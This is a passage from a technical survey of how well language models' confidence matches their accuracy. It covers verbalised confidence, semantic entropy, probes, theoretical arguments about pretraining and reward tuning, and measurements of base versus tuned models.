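A user can also ask the model for several guesses, each with its own probability. The model might then give Jefferson 0.80, Adams 0.12 and Monroe 0.05. Tian and colleagues took this idea from the finding in psychology that considering alternatives reduces people's overconfidence.

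### Semantic confidence

If researchers ask the example question ten times, they might get "Thomas Jefferson" five times, "Jefferson" once, "It was Thomas Jefferson" once, "John Adams" twice and "James Monroe" once. Seven replies name Jefferson, so the semantic confidence is 0.70. With unlimited samples it would be 0.75. An estimate from ten samples typically differs from that value by about 0.14 by chance.

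The difficult step is deciding which replies mean the same thing. Kuhn and colleagues treat two replies as equivalent if each implies the other in the context of the question, and use a small language model to check this. Its judgments matched their own labels in about 93% of cases on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Grouping the replies takes little computation compared with generating them, and they found that fewer than 20 replies were often enough.

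Their measure of uncertainty is semantic entropy. If *p*(*c*) is the total probability of all replies with meaning *c*, then

semantic entropy = −Σ_c *p*(*c*) log *p*(*c*).

Semantic entropy is zero when every reply has the same meaning, and grows as the replies spread over more meanings. In the example, the entropy is 1.38 over the five wordings but only 0.73 over the three meanings, because much of the apparent uncertainty was about how to phrase "Jefferson". Semantic entropy measures uncertainty about a question, not the probability that a given answer is right, so researchers can test its discrimination but must convert it to a probability before they can measure calibration. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (2025) describes a later version that uses counts of how often each meaning appears instead of the model's probabilities, so it also works when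 only the model's text is available.

Sampling has two notable limits. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives the same reply, so semantic confidence is always 1. Agreement between samples can also reveal only errors that vary from sample to sample, and a model that has learnt a popular myth may repeat it every time. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) presents its method as a detector of confabulations, which are arbitrary wrong answers and only a subset of a model's false outputs.

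### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that uses the model's activations, the numbers its network computes while processing text, to estimate the probability that an answer is right. Training one requires access to the activations and a set of answers already marked right or wrong. Once trained, the probe adds almost no computation.

Kapoor and colleagues compared probes that left the language model unchanged with versions that also adjusted the model slightly using LoRA, which adds a small number of trainable parameters. The plain probe beat token probability and prompting on multiple-choice questions, but good results on open-ended questions required adjusting the model. Training on about a thousand marked answers was enough to outperform the other methods.

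Kadavath and colleagues trained predictors that estimate a model's chance of success before it answers. For each question, they sampled 30 answers, used the share that were right as the target, and trained the whole model together with an added output. The version trained only on trivia could lose discrimination as well as calibration on other tasks. Its AUROC was 0.86 on new trivia questions but 0.61 on a story-completion test. Adding story completion and other tasks to the training data raised the story-completion AUROC to 0.85.

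It is unclear how far such predictors draw on a model's knowledge of itself, since they may partly learn which questions are hard for any model. Kadavath and colleagues found that their models were somewhat better at predicting their own success than another model's. But Kapoor and colleagues found that capable models readily learned to estimate whether other models' answers were right, without seeing those models' internal states.

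### Two early comparisons

In 2023, Tian and colleagues tested five preference-tuned models on 1,000 questions from each of TriviaQA and SciQ, and on 817 from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. They concluded that verbalised confidence was typically better calibrated than the models' probabilities, often with half the ECE.

Token probabilities were unavailable for most of these models, so Tian and colleagues estimated an answer's probability from ten samples grouped by meaning. Their baseline was therefore a form of semantic confidence, though later work often cites the result as a comparison with token probability. The table shows ECE on SciQ.

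| Model | Ten samples | One guess with a stated probability | Four guesses with stated probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 |
| GPT-4 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| Claude 1 | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.151 |
| Claude 2 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.048 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.105 |

On these questions, asking for one guess improved calibration slightly or moderately for three models and worsened it for both Claude models. The large improvement came from asking for four guesses. On TriviaQA, asking for one guess was enough to reduce ECE from 0.140 to 0.068 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.078 to 0.024 for GPT-4.

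Verbalised confidence was closer to the models' actual accuracy, but its discrimination, or how well it separated correct answers from wrong ones, improved much less and not in every case. Tian and colleagues measured discrimination by the area under a curve like the accuracy-rejection curve, where higher is better. With four guesses on SciQ, this area rose from 0.752 to 0.763 for GPT-3.5 but fell from 0.786 to 0.667 for Claude 1.

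Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*. They asked five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to answer eight sets of questions on arithmetic, common sense, symbolic reasoning, law and ethics, and to state their confidence in each answer. The models mostly gave figures between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. Average ECE ranged from 0.52 for GPT-3 to 0.18 for GPT-4, and even GPT-4 had an average AUROC of only 0.63.

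When GPT-4 reasoned step by step on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, its confidence had a low ECE but did not discriminate between right and wrong answers. It got 93.6% of the problems right and gave 100% confidence every time, for an ECE of 0.064.

Repeated sampling did better than a single stated confidence. For GPT-3.5, switching to agreement among five answers raised AUROC from 0.55 to 0.93 on GSM8K, but only from 0.52 to 0.66 on professional law.

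The two studies seem to disagree about sampling, but they used different kinds of questions. Wrong answers to arithmetic questions tend to differ from one another, whereas a misconception can produce the same wrong answer each time. This could explain why sampling did poorly on TruthfulQA, where GPT-4's ECE was 0.445. The studies also used different prompts, so the type of question may not fully explain the disagreement.

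### Results for newer models

Several 2026 studies favour token probability, at least for models that answer without lengthy reasoning. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.16–0.27 for verbalised confidence in four models, against 0.03–0.11 for token probability. The comparison is uneven because only the token probabilities were temperature-corrected. After a separate correction, the ECE of verbalised confidence fell to 0.005–0.032, so most of the error came from the scale of the numbers. Nikas and colleagues also found token-based confidence consistently better calibrated in preliminary tests on recent open models, and used it for their main experiments.

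Recent studies find the same bunching that Xiong and colleagues observed. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage. Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, show the same pattern. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses per mathematics question from three small models. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a stated confidence below 0.5, and high values were common even among wrong answers. The bunching persisted when they trained one model with a reward for calibration.

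In reasoning models, the token probability of an answer can be high even when the reasoning behind it is doubtful. Once the working has reached "so the total is 12", the model is almost certain to give 12 as its final answer, however doubtful the earlier steps were. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that token probability discriminated better than verbalised confidence in four models that did not use reasoning. In reasoning models, verbalised confidence did better in four of seven comparisons.

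Every method can perform poorly on hard questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared semantic confidence, verbalised confidence and P(True) for GPT-4.1 mini on 50 questions from GPQA, a difficult science test. Semantic confidence had the highest rank correlation with correctness, at 0.31, but verbalised confidence worked best for choosing which answers to discard. With so few questions, these differences could easily be due to chance. On AIME, a mathematics competition, the model gave a usable verbalised confidence for only 3 of 50 problems.

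### What verbalised confidence responds to

Kumaran proposes that a model's stated confidence mainly reflects how ready it is to stand by its answer. In his experiments, a model answered a question and rated its confidence. Later, in a new prompt, the model saw its answer and could either give it to an imaginary user or say "I don't know". If stated confidence were purely an estimate of correctness, it should predict this choice mostly because the model withholds wrong answers more often than right ones.

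Verbalised confidence predicted the choice better than it predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC across eight models and several prompts and question sets. Token probability showed no reliable difference between the two.

Part of this gap has a simpler explanation. If the model withholds any answer whose confidence falls below some threshold, confidence will predict very well whether the model answers, even if it is only a rough estimate of correctness. To test this, Kumaran removed the part of verbalised confidence that token probability could account for. In the models without reasoning, the remainder still predicted whether the model answered (median AUROC 0.64), but it predicted correctness only at about chance level (median 0.49). The test relies on token probability capturing most of the model's evidence about correctness, which is more plausible for these models than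 for reasoning models.

Probes gave similar results. Kumaran trained them on the activations of Google's Gemma 4 31B just after it answered, before it received the second prompt. A probe for the later choice reached an AUROC of 0.94, while one for correctness levelled off at about 0.66. Miao and Ungar (2026), cited in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, found that models represent calibration and verbalised confidence along perpendicular directions in their activations. A model may therefore hold information about its accuracy that its stated confidence does not express.

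### How the prompt changes the result

Even a single method can give very different results depending on the prompt. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) collected answers and stated probabilities from five open models on four question sets, making 20 combinations. They kept each answer, stated probability and grade fixed, and measured the answer's token probability after different prompts. One prompt contained only the question, and another was the original prompt, which asked for a guess and its probability.

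| | Token probability after the bare question | Token probability after the original prompt | Verbalised confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average ECE | 0.309 | 0.308 | 0.433 |
| Average AUROC | 0.568 | 0.757 | 0.702 |

The average token probability rose from 0.149 after the bare question to 0.732 after the original prompt. Average ECE stayed the same only because underconfidence had turned into overconfidence. Verbalised confidence had a higher average AUROC than token probability after the bare question, but a lower one after the original prompt. Under each score, the better method clearly changed in 8 of the 20 combinations. The wording of the instruction caused most of the effect, which was much smaller for most models when they chose from lettered options.

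Verbalised confidence was also sensitive to wording. When Kim and Kang supplied the answers, models gave the standard form of a correct answer 11 points more confidence than they gave another accepted form, but only about 6 points more than they gave a plausible wrong answer.

Anyone who claims that a model is calibrated therefore needs to name the method of obtaining confidence, the prompt, and the set of questions. Tian and colleagues found that GPT-4 had an ECE of 0.024 on TriviaQA when it stated a probability for one guess, but 0.350 on TruthfulQA with the same prompt. On SciQ, its ECE was 0.201 with one guess and 0.056 with four. These details also matter to anyone who uses confidence to decide which answers to show or check. Kim and Kang found that a correction fitted to token probabilities under one prompt did not carry over to another, and they advise setting any threshold with the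 prompt the system will use.

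## Theory: why pretraining produces calibration and reward training need not

Suppose a base model gives 70% of its probability to its favourite answer on each of many questions, and the favourite is right only 60% of the time. If the model moved ten points of probability from its favourite to the alternatives, keeping the alternatives in proportion, the pretraining penalty of −log *p* would rise on the 60% of questions where the favourite is right and fall on the other 40%. The average change would be

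0.6 × log(0.7/0.6) + 0.4 × log(0.3/0.4) ≈ −0.023.

The model would therefore predict text slightly better if it were less confident. Training that makes every easy reduction in the penalty should remove the overconfidence, even though calibration is not an explicit objective.

### Calibration and prediction loss

Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, prove an exact version of this for models that predict yes-or-no outcomes. Such a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no relabelling of its confidence, such as reading every 0.7 as 0.6, would lower its average loss under a strictly proper scoring rule. Among all the cases with a confidence of 0.7, the single number that gives the lowest average loss is the true frequency of the outcome, so relabelling them helps only if that frequency is not 0.7. A model can meet this condition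 and still be far from the best possible predictor.

Minimising a proper loss does not guarantee calibration, however. Błasiok and colleagues give an example with logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to the probability of a "yes". The true probability is 0 when *x* is below −1, one half when *x* is between −1 and 1, and 1 when *x* is above 1. An S-shaped curve cannot follow these steps, so even the curve with the lowest loss is badly miscalibrated. Always predicting 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated but would have a higher loss. Logistic regression cannot express the adjustment to its predictions that would correct the miscalibration, but a deep neural network could with a few more layers.

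Calibration on new questions also depends on the loss on new data. Earlier image classifiers were trained on small datasets until they fitted the examples almost perfectly, so a low training loss was a poor guide to the loss on new images. Many language models train on each piece of text about once, so their training loss is close to their loss on new text of the same kind. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that this difference is why those classifiers were often miscalibrated and language models often are not.

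The pressure towards calibration is weak when the error is small. An error of 10 percentage points on every answer adds 0.01 to the Brier score, and an error of 2 points adds only 0.0004. The theory therefore gives more reason to expect approximate calibration than perfect calibration.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, reach a similar conclusion with a simpler argument. They take all the texts to which a model gives more than some threshold probability, multiply those probabilities by a factor *s*, and rescale all the probabilities to add up to 1. The slope of the loss at *s* = 1 is the difference between how often the model generates such texts and how often they occur in the training data. If the model generates them too often, a slightly smaller *s* would lower the loss. A small difference is a weaker property than a low ECE because it involves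 only one threshold, but they also assume less about what training can achieve.

Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated base model must make errors. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from a pattern, so a model that has not learnt it can only spread its probability over the possible dates. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to give false dates for at least 20% of birthdays. The model can still be calibrated while giving these false dates, because it assigns each one a low probability.

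### From tokens to meanings

A model's confidence in an answer is split among the many ways of wording it, so calibration on the next token does not guarantee calibration on the meaning of its replies, known as semantic calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues propose a mechanism by which pretraining could produce semantic calibration as a by-product.

A rule first assigns every possible reply to a group, such as all replies that name Paris as the capital of France. A group's probability is the sum of the probabilities of its replies. The model's semantic confidence, *v*, is the probability of its largest group, and its answer counts as right if that group has the correct meaning. The mathematics allows any grouping rule, but a model may be calibrated under one rule and not under another.

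Now consider a correction that multiplies the probability of every reply in the largest group by exp(*w*) and rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. If the largest group is right on a fraction *a* of the questions where its probability is *v*, the correction changes the average loss on those questions by

log(1 − *v* + *v* exp(*w*)) − *aw*.

At *w* = 0, the slope of this expression is *v* − *a*, which is zero only if confidence equals accuracy. Because the curve is bowl-shaped, no correction of this kind can lower the loss when that slope is zero. With *v* = 0.7 and *a* = 0.6, the best multiplier is about 0.64. It reduces the largest group's probability from 0.70 to 0.45, and rescaling then brings it to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.30) = 0.60.

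This is the idea behind their Theorem 7. A model is perfectly calibrated on its top group if and only if it is locally loss-optimal, meaning that no correction based on its semantic confidence would lower its loss. The theorem holds for every model, grouping and set of questions.

Training may still fail to find the correction. The model generates one token at a time, so it has to start making a Paris-type reply less likely with its first token. To do this on the right questions and by the right amount, it must predict the spread of its own answers before it starts generating, though it does not need to identify the correct one.

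Theorem 10 shows how simple the correction is for a model that can make such predictions. Let *g* be the chance that the reply will end up in the largest group if the model writes a particular token next. The corrected probability of that token is proportional to

original probability × [1 + (exp(*w*) − 1)*g*].

With a multiplier of 0.64, the probability of the first token "Paris" (*g* = 1) is multiplied by 0.64, while that of "Rome" (*g* = 0) doesn't change. A noncommittal opening such as "It", after which the model would name Paris 70% of the time, has its probability multiplied by 0.75. The probabilities are then rescaled to add up to 1. A model that can already compute *g* needs only a small extra circuit to make this adjustment.

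Parts of the argument remain conjectural, as the table shows.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| A model is calibrated by meaning exactly when no correction based on its semantic confidence lowers its loss | Proved |
| A model that can predict its own answers throughout a reply can represent the correction with a small extra circuit | Proved |
| Such a model can also easily learn the correction in training | Conjectured |
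| Pretraining leaves no easily learnt improvement unused | Assumed, with a proof of a weaker result |

The weaker result, a 2024 finding that Nakkiran and colleagues cite, is about corrections that a small network can represent. If training finds the lowest loss among slightly larger networks, those corrections can barely reduce it further. Real pretraining does not find the lowest possible loss, so the result makes the assumption more plausible but does not prove it.

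### Testing the mechanism

Nakkiran and colleagues draw three predictions from the theory, and acknowledge that versions of them had appeared before:

- Base models should be semantically calibrated when they answer directly.
- Tuning with an objective other than the pretraining loss can break this calibration.
- Step-by-step reasoning can break it even in base models, because a model that has to work through a problem usually cannot predict its final answer in advance.

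They tested these predictions in more than 650 evaluations. The models were base and instruct (post-trained) versions from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from GSM8K, OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition-level mathematics), TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Each prompt included five example questions with answers in one of three styles: a word or short phrase, a complete sentence or, for mathematics only, step-by-step reasoning.

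For each question, they estimated semantic confidence from 50 replies sampled at temperature 1. They fixed the smoothing width of SmoothECE at 0.05 to make the scores easier to compare with ordinary ECE.

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly in a phrase or a sentence. This included models with fewer than a billion parameters, and more accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. Kadavath and colleagues had found that calibration improved with size on multiple-choice questions, so the effect of scale may depend on the format or on how confidence is measured.

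Many of the instruct models were miscalibrated, and most of those were overconfident. This fits the prediction but does not show which stage of post-training was responsible. The paper's conference version therefore attributes the miscalibration to "instruction-tuning procedures", whereas the earlier preprint referred to reinforcement learning.

A comparison of three versions of Mistral-7B comes closer to isolating the cause. One was the base model, one had supervised instruction tuning, and one had both supervised tuning and DPO. The base and supervised models were trained with the same kind of loss, and both were better calibrated than the DPO model, which was significantly miscalibrated. The result matches the theory, but it comes from one model family, and the DPO stage introduced new data as well as a new objective.

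Supervised tuning can also harm calibration. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) reports that calibration on TriviaQA worsened in reasoning models tuned only with supervised examples or only with reinforcement learning. A model tuned with both, GLM-4-Z1-32B, had an ECE of 0.12, slightly better than its base model's 0.146. Both findings are consistent with the theory. Instruction examples are far fewer than pretraining texts and may not resemble the test questions, so a low loss on them does not guarantee a low loss on those questions. The theory gives no reason to expect reinforcement learning to improve calibration, but it does not rule this out.

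### Why step-by-step reasoning leaves base models underconfident

On both sets of mathematics problems, the base models were well calibrated when they answered immediately but underconfident when they reasoned first, so mathematics itself did not cause the underconfidence. The theory explains why calibration might fail when a model reasons first, since the model cannot know its answer before working through the problem, but it does not predict whether the model will be overconfident or underconfident.

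The underconfidence follows from how the experiment defines confidence and accuracy. Confidence is the share of sampled answers that match the most common one, and accuracy is how often the most common answer is right. If 30 of 50 chains of reasoning lead to the right answer and the other 20 go wrong in different ways, the most common answer is right but its confidence is only 60%. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always right, even when it had a modest share of the votes, so accuracy was close to 100% and average confidence was well below that. The underconfidence applies only when someone takes the most common of many answers. A user who sees a single reply to the question in the example has only a 60% chance of getting the right answer.

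The instruct models were also underconfident on GSM8K when they reasoned step by step, but overconfident on the harder problems in OpenMathInstruct-2. In these results, reasoning therefore did not consistently make models overconfident or underconfident.

Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the proposed condition directly, by measuring how well a model could learn to predict its own answers. They used base versions of Qwen2.5 in five sizes, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, with each of the three styles of reply, which made 15 cases on GSM8K. For each case, they trained a LoRA adapter to read the question and immediately produce the short answers the original model would have given, in the same proportions. In the step-by-step cases, the adapter had to skip all the working. Training required no answer key because the targets were the model's own answers, right or wrong.

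The better an adapter could do this, the better calibrated the original model was. The test is useful because it can predict miscalibration without marking any answers. Most of the poorly predicted cases involved step-by-step reasoning, though, so much of the correlation reflects the difference between reasoning and answering directly. The exception was the smallest model answering in sentences, where the adapter did poorly and the model was also poorly calibrated. That case is better evidence that predictability matters in its own right.

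### Why rewarding correct answers can produce overconfidence

Consider a set of questions that a model cannot tell apart, where answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%. If the model gives answer A with probability *p*, its average pretraining loss is lowest at *p* = 0.6. Now suppose it instead receives a reward of 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. Its expected reward is

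0.6*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*) = 0.4 + 0.2*p*,

which is highest at *p* = 1. Always answering A earns 0.60 on average, while answering A 60% of the time earns only 0.52. The best strategy gives answers that are 60% accurate with 100% confidence. The reward therefore has the same fault as the absolute-difference score described earlier.

This reward also discourages the model from saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues point out that this answer scores zero under right-or-wrong marking, so any guess with some chance of being correct scores better on average.

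Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that the objective used in training with verifiable rewards leads to overconfidence. Without a term that encourages variety, a model earns the highest reward only if it gives no probability to wrong responses. The paper states that all the probability must go to one correct response, but dividing it among several correct responses earns the same reward. The model's certainty is justified on training questions that it has learnt to solve, but Ma and colleagues argue that this certainty carries over to similar new questions on which the model may be wrong. When they trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems, its average confidence on a competition test rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the part of its ECE due to overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

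### Adding a penalty for moving away from the original model

In preference tuning, developers usually combine the reward with a penalty for changing the model too much. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that without this penalty, the best policy would put all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or divide it among texts that tie for the highest score.

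Let π₀(*y*) be the probability of reply *y* under the original model, often called the reference model, and π(*y*) its probability after tuning. If *r*(*y*) is the reward, training aims to maximise

Σ_y π(*y*)*r*(*y*) − β Σ_y π(*y*) log(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)).

The first sum is the expected reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities differ more. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty.

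To find the optimum, *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) uses a Lagrange multiplier λ to ensure that the probabilities add up to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(*y*) to zero gives

*r*(*y*) − β[log(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) + 1] + λ = 0.

Solving for π(*y*) and collecting the constants into a single factor *Z* gives

π(*y*) = π₀(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*.

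The tuned model therefore multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by an exponential function of the reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced DPO, derives the same optimum, so the formula describes the target of both RLHF with a KL penalty and DPO.

Suppose the reference model gives two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the first answer's reward is higher by 1, and β is 0.2. The ratio of their probabilities after tuning is

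(0.6/0.4) × exp(1/0.2) = 1.5 × 148.4 ≈ 223,

so the favoured answer has a probability of about 0.996. If the first answer is right 60% of the time and the reward favours it every time, a well-calibrated model has become overconfident by almost 40 points. The table shows how the favoured answer's probability depends on β.

| β | Reward favours the answer that started at 0.6 | Reward favours the answer that started at 0.4 |
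|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| 0.2 | 0.996 | 0.990 |

These numbers are illustrative and are not estimates for any real system. Reward gaps differ between questions, and training may stop well before it reaches the optimum.

Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior belief and the reward as evidence. This helps explain why a small β has such a large effect. A reward gap of 1 between two answers corresponds to a 73% chance that the higher-reward answer is preferred, or odds of about 2.7 to 1. With β = 1, tuning multiplies the model's odds of giving that answer over the other by 2.7. With β = 0.2, it does so five times, as if the same mild preference were five separate pieces of evidence.

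The formula does not tie the size of this change to accuracy. If the reward favours right answers, accuracy and confidence both rise, and calibration depends on whether they rise by the same amount. A suitable reward could correct the overconfidence of the model that was right 60% of the time at 70% confidence. With β = 0.2, making the same correction on every question would require giving the favourite answer about 0.09 less reward than the alternatives, even though the favourite is usually right. Judges who compare answers have no reason to produce that gap, and a reward model that favours confident wording would have the opposite effect.

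The formula also suggests that a temperature correction can undo the damage if the reward rises in proportion to the log probability under the reference model. Tuning then has the same effect as lowering the temperature, and raising it again restores the original probabilities. That could be why a temperature of 2.5 largely repaired the calibration of the assistant that Kadavath and colleagues tested. But if the reward moves an answer above one that the reference model ranked higher, no temperature can restore the original order.

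A model can lose diversity without losing calibration. GX-Chen et al. (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the KL-regularised objective reduces diversity whichever algorithm is used to optimise it. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that when the KL penalty is weak and the model cannot match the ideal distribution, training tends to concentrate probability on a few correct outputs. If a model only stops using some wordings of "Paris", its semantic confidence is unchanged. Calibration worsens when probability moves from one answer to another without a matching change in accuracy.

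### Rewards for stated confidence

The KL penalty does not protect verbalised confidence either. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) points out that developers train reward models on comparisons between responses, not on stated probabilities paired with outcomes. The resulting reward is not a proper scoring rule, and the penalty limits how far the model's output can change regardless of whether a stated "90%" is accurate.

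Reinforcement learning can produce calibrated statements if the reward is a proper scoring rule, but calibration also depends on the details of the algorithm. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) studied models trained to predict the probability of uncertain events with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and usually divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The models became overconfident when this division was included, but their predictions were calibrated when it was removed.

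For example, suppose an event occurs 80% of the time, the model's predictions are close to 0.8, and the reward is the log of the probability it gave to the outcome. Raising the prediction slightly increases the reward at a rate of 1/0.8 = 1.25 if the event occurs and reduces it at a rate of 1/0.2 = 5 if it does not. The average effect is 0.8 × 1.25 − 0.2 × 5 = 0, so training does not push the prediction in either direction. But rewards within a group vary four times as much when the event does not occur as when it does. Dividing by the standard deviation removes that difference, and the average effect of raising the prediction becomes roughly 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The larger penalties when the event does not occur no longer offset the more frequent gains when it does, so the model becomes overconfident.

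### What the theory leaves open

Strictly, the theory of semantic calibration applies only to questions drawn from the same distribution as the training data. Nobody pretrains a model only on TriviaQA, but Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pretraining data is so large and varied that models may behave as if they had trained on such questions. To be calibrated on each of several question sets, a model must also be able to tell the sets apart. Otherwise it could be overconfident on one and underconfident on another, with the errors cancelling overall. Mathematics is easy to distinguish from trivia, but it may be harder to distinguish questions about well-documented people from questions about poorly documented ones.

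The argument can fail on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. Its answer key rejects the answers that often appear in ordinary text. A model that has learnt how often people repeat a myth could be well calibrated as a predictor of text and still be confidently wrong. Nakkiran and colleagues would expect miscalibration on such questions, but did not test them.

The theory also explains little about discrimination. A calibrated model with the same semantic confidence in every answer would pass the test of local loss optimality in Theorem 7, and only a correction that used more information about each question could improve the model. The mechanism does not extend to the probability of every possible answer, because the model would have to learn too many corrections.

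Nakkiran and colleagues leave open whether pretraining also produces calibrated verbalised confidence. Their argument does not directly apply to it, because the words "I'm 90% sure" in a training text describe the writer's confidence. The pretraining loss rewards a model for predicting that figure, whether or not it matches how often the model itself would be right.

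## Measurements of models before and after tuning

The best-known evidence that tuning harms calibration is a pair of charts in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI tested GPT-4 on part of MMLU before and after post-training, and recorded the probability the model gave each of the four options, A to D. Before post-training, the model's confidence generally matched the share of options that were correct, but afterwards the match was significantly worse. The same post-training made GPT-4 much better at avoiding the misconceptions in TruthfulQA, so the model's quality did not decline in general.

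The charts compare only the beginning and end of post-training, for one model and one type of question. Most later comparisons use open models, because their developers often release the base model and the tuned version, and sometimes versions from the stages in between.

### Early studies of open models

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, did the tuning themselves, which let them vary one factor at a time. They started from LLaMA-7B, a base model from Meta, and tuned it on either Alpaca or OpenAssistant. Alpaca contains 52,000 instructions with responses, which an OpenAI model generated from 175 tasks written by people. OpenAssistant is a collection of conversations written by volunteers. They took equally large samples from both and trained on each for up to three passes. They either adjusted all of the model's parameters or trained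 only the few that LoRA adds.

They measured ECE on three tasks: predicting the next token of ordinary text, completing names in Wikipedia passages, and answering MMLU questions. Instruction tuning generally made calibration worse on all three. Fine-tuning all parameters on Alpaca did the most harm, and fine-tuning them on OpenAssistant did less. With LoRA, the harm was small, and further passes through the data often changed ECE by only about 0.001.

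On MMLU, however, the tuned model was better calibrated than the original LLaMA after one pass through OpenAssistant, perhaps because it had learnt to follow the test's instructions. Further passes quickly reversed the gain. Zhu and colleagues concluded that calibration worsens as the model fits a small set of examples more closely.

They then applied RLHF to the model that had been trained on Alpaca for three passes, and found no significant further loss of calibration. Three details of the experiment weaken this as evidence that RLHF is harmless. They again used LoRA, which had limited the damage from instruction tuning. The starting model was already the worst calibrated of those they had tuned. And GPT-4, rather than people, had ranked the responses used to train the reward model.

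A year later, Oh and Hwang (2024), in *Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?*, found that the answer depended on how they measured it. They compared base and tuned versions of seven models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, including Llama 3, Mistral, Gemma and OLMo. The questions came from five multiple-choice sets on school science, everyday situations, medicine and the subjects of MMLU. They used two calibration scores and three ways of obtaining confidence from the model's token scores:

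- the total score of all the tokens in the text of each option
- the lowest-scoring token in the text of each option
- the score of the option's letter

When confidence was computed from the total score of each option's text, ECE sometimes fell after tuning. It fell for OLMo 7B and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending to a description, and for Llama 3 8B on the humanities questions in MMLU. In the same cases, static calibration error, which averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over the probabilities of all the options, rose or barely changed.

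Even static calibration error fell in some cases when Oh and Hwang used the lowest-scoring token. For Mistral 7B, it fell by about 6% on both HellaSwag and PIQA, a test of practical knowledge about objects. When they used the answer letters instead, the error rose for every model on every question set. They call this the stricter analysis because letters do not overlap as answers such as "2.2 × 10¹¹ kg" and "2.2 × 10¹⁴ kg" do, and because static calibration error covers every option. Those are good reasons, but this was also one of six combinations of calibration score and confidence signal that they tried. Their results better support a claim about confidence in answer letters than one about confidence in general.

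Ranked by relative increase in static calibration error, the models kept nearly the same order whichever questions Oh and Hwang used. OLMo 7B always had the largest increase and Qwen2 72B the smallest. Since the models have similar designs, Oh and Hwang attribute the order mainly to the tuning data and algorithms. However, the two largest models usually had two of the three smallest increases, so size may also play a part.

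Models that answer questions about images are another exception. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) compared versions of LLaVA and Qwen-VL before and after fine-tuning. Calibration worsened on some question sets but improved on more.

### Six open models in 2026

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, June 2026) separated the effect of tuning on calibration from that of the chat template, which marks the user's and the assistant's turns in a chatbot's input. Earlier researchers had usually tested base models with plain text and tuned models with the template, so they could not tell whether tuning or the template affected calibration.

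Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense tested six pairs of base and tuned models on MMLU questions. They ran each tuned model twice, once with the plain prompt used for the base model and once with the chat template. They measured confidence as the token probability of the answer letters. The table shows the resulting ECE.

| Model | Base model | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat template | Wrong answers with chat template |
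|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 21% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 27% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 17% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 42% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 26% |

Tuning raised ECE by an average of 13.1 percentage points, and the chat template added another 2.7 points. Each change raised ECE in all six models. Accuracy also improved, by 3.7 points from tuning and 1.1 from the template. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense attribute this pattern to developers training for what they measure and generally not measuring calibration.

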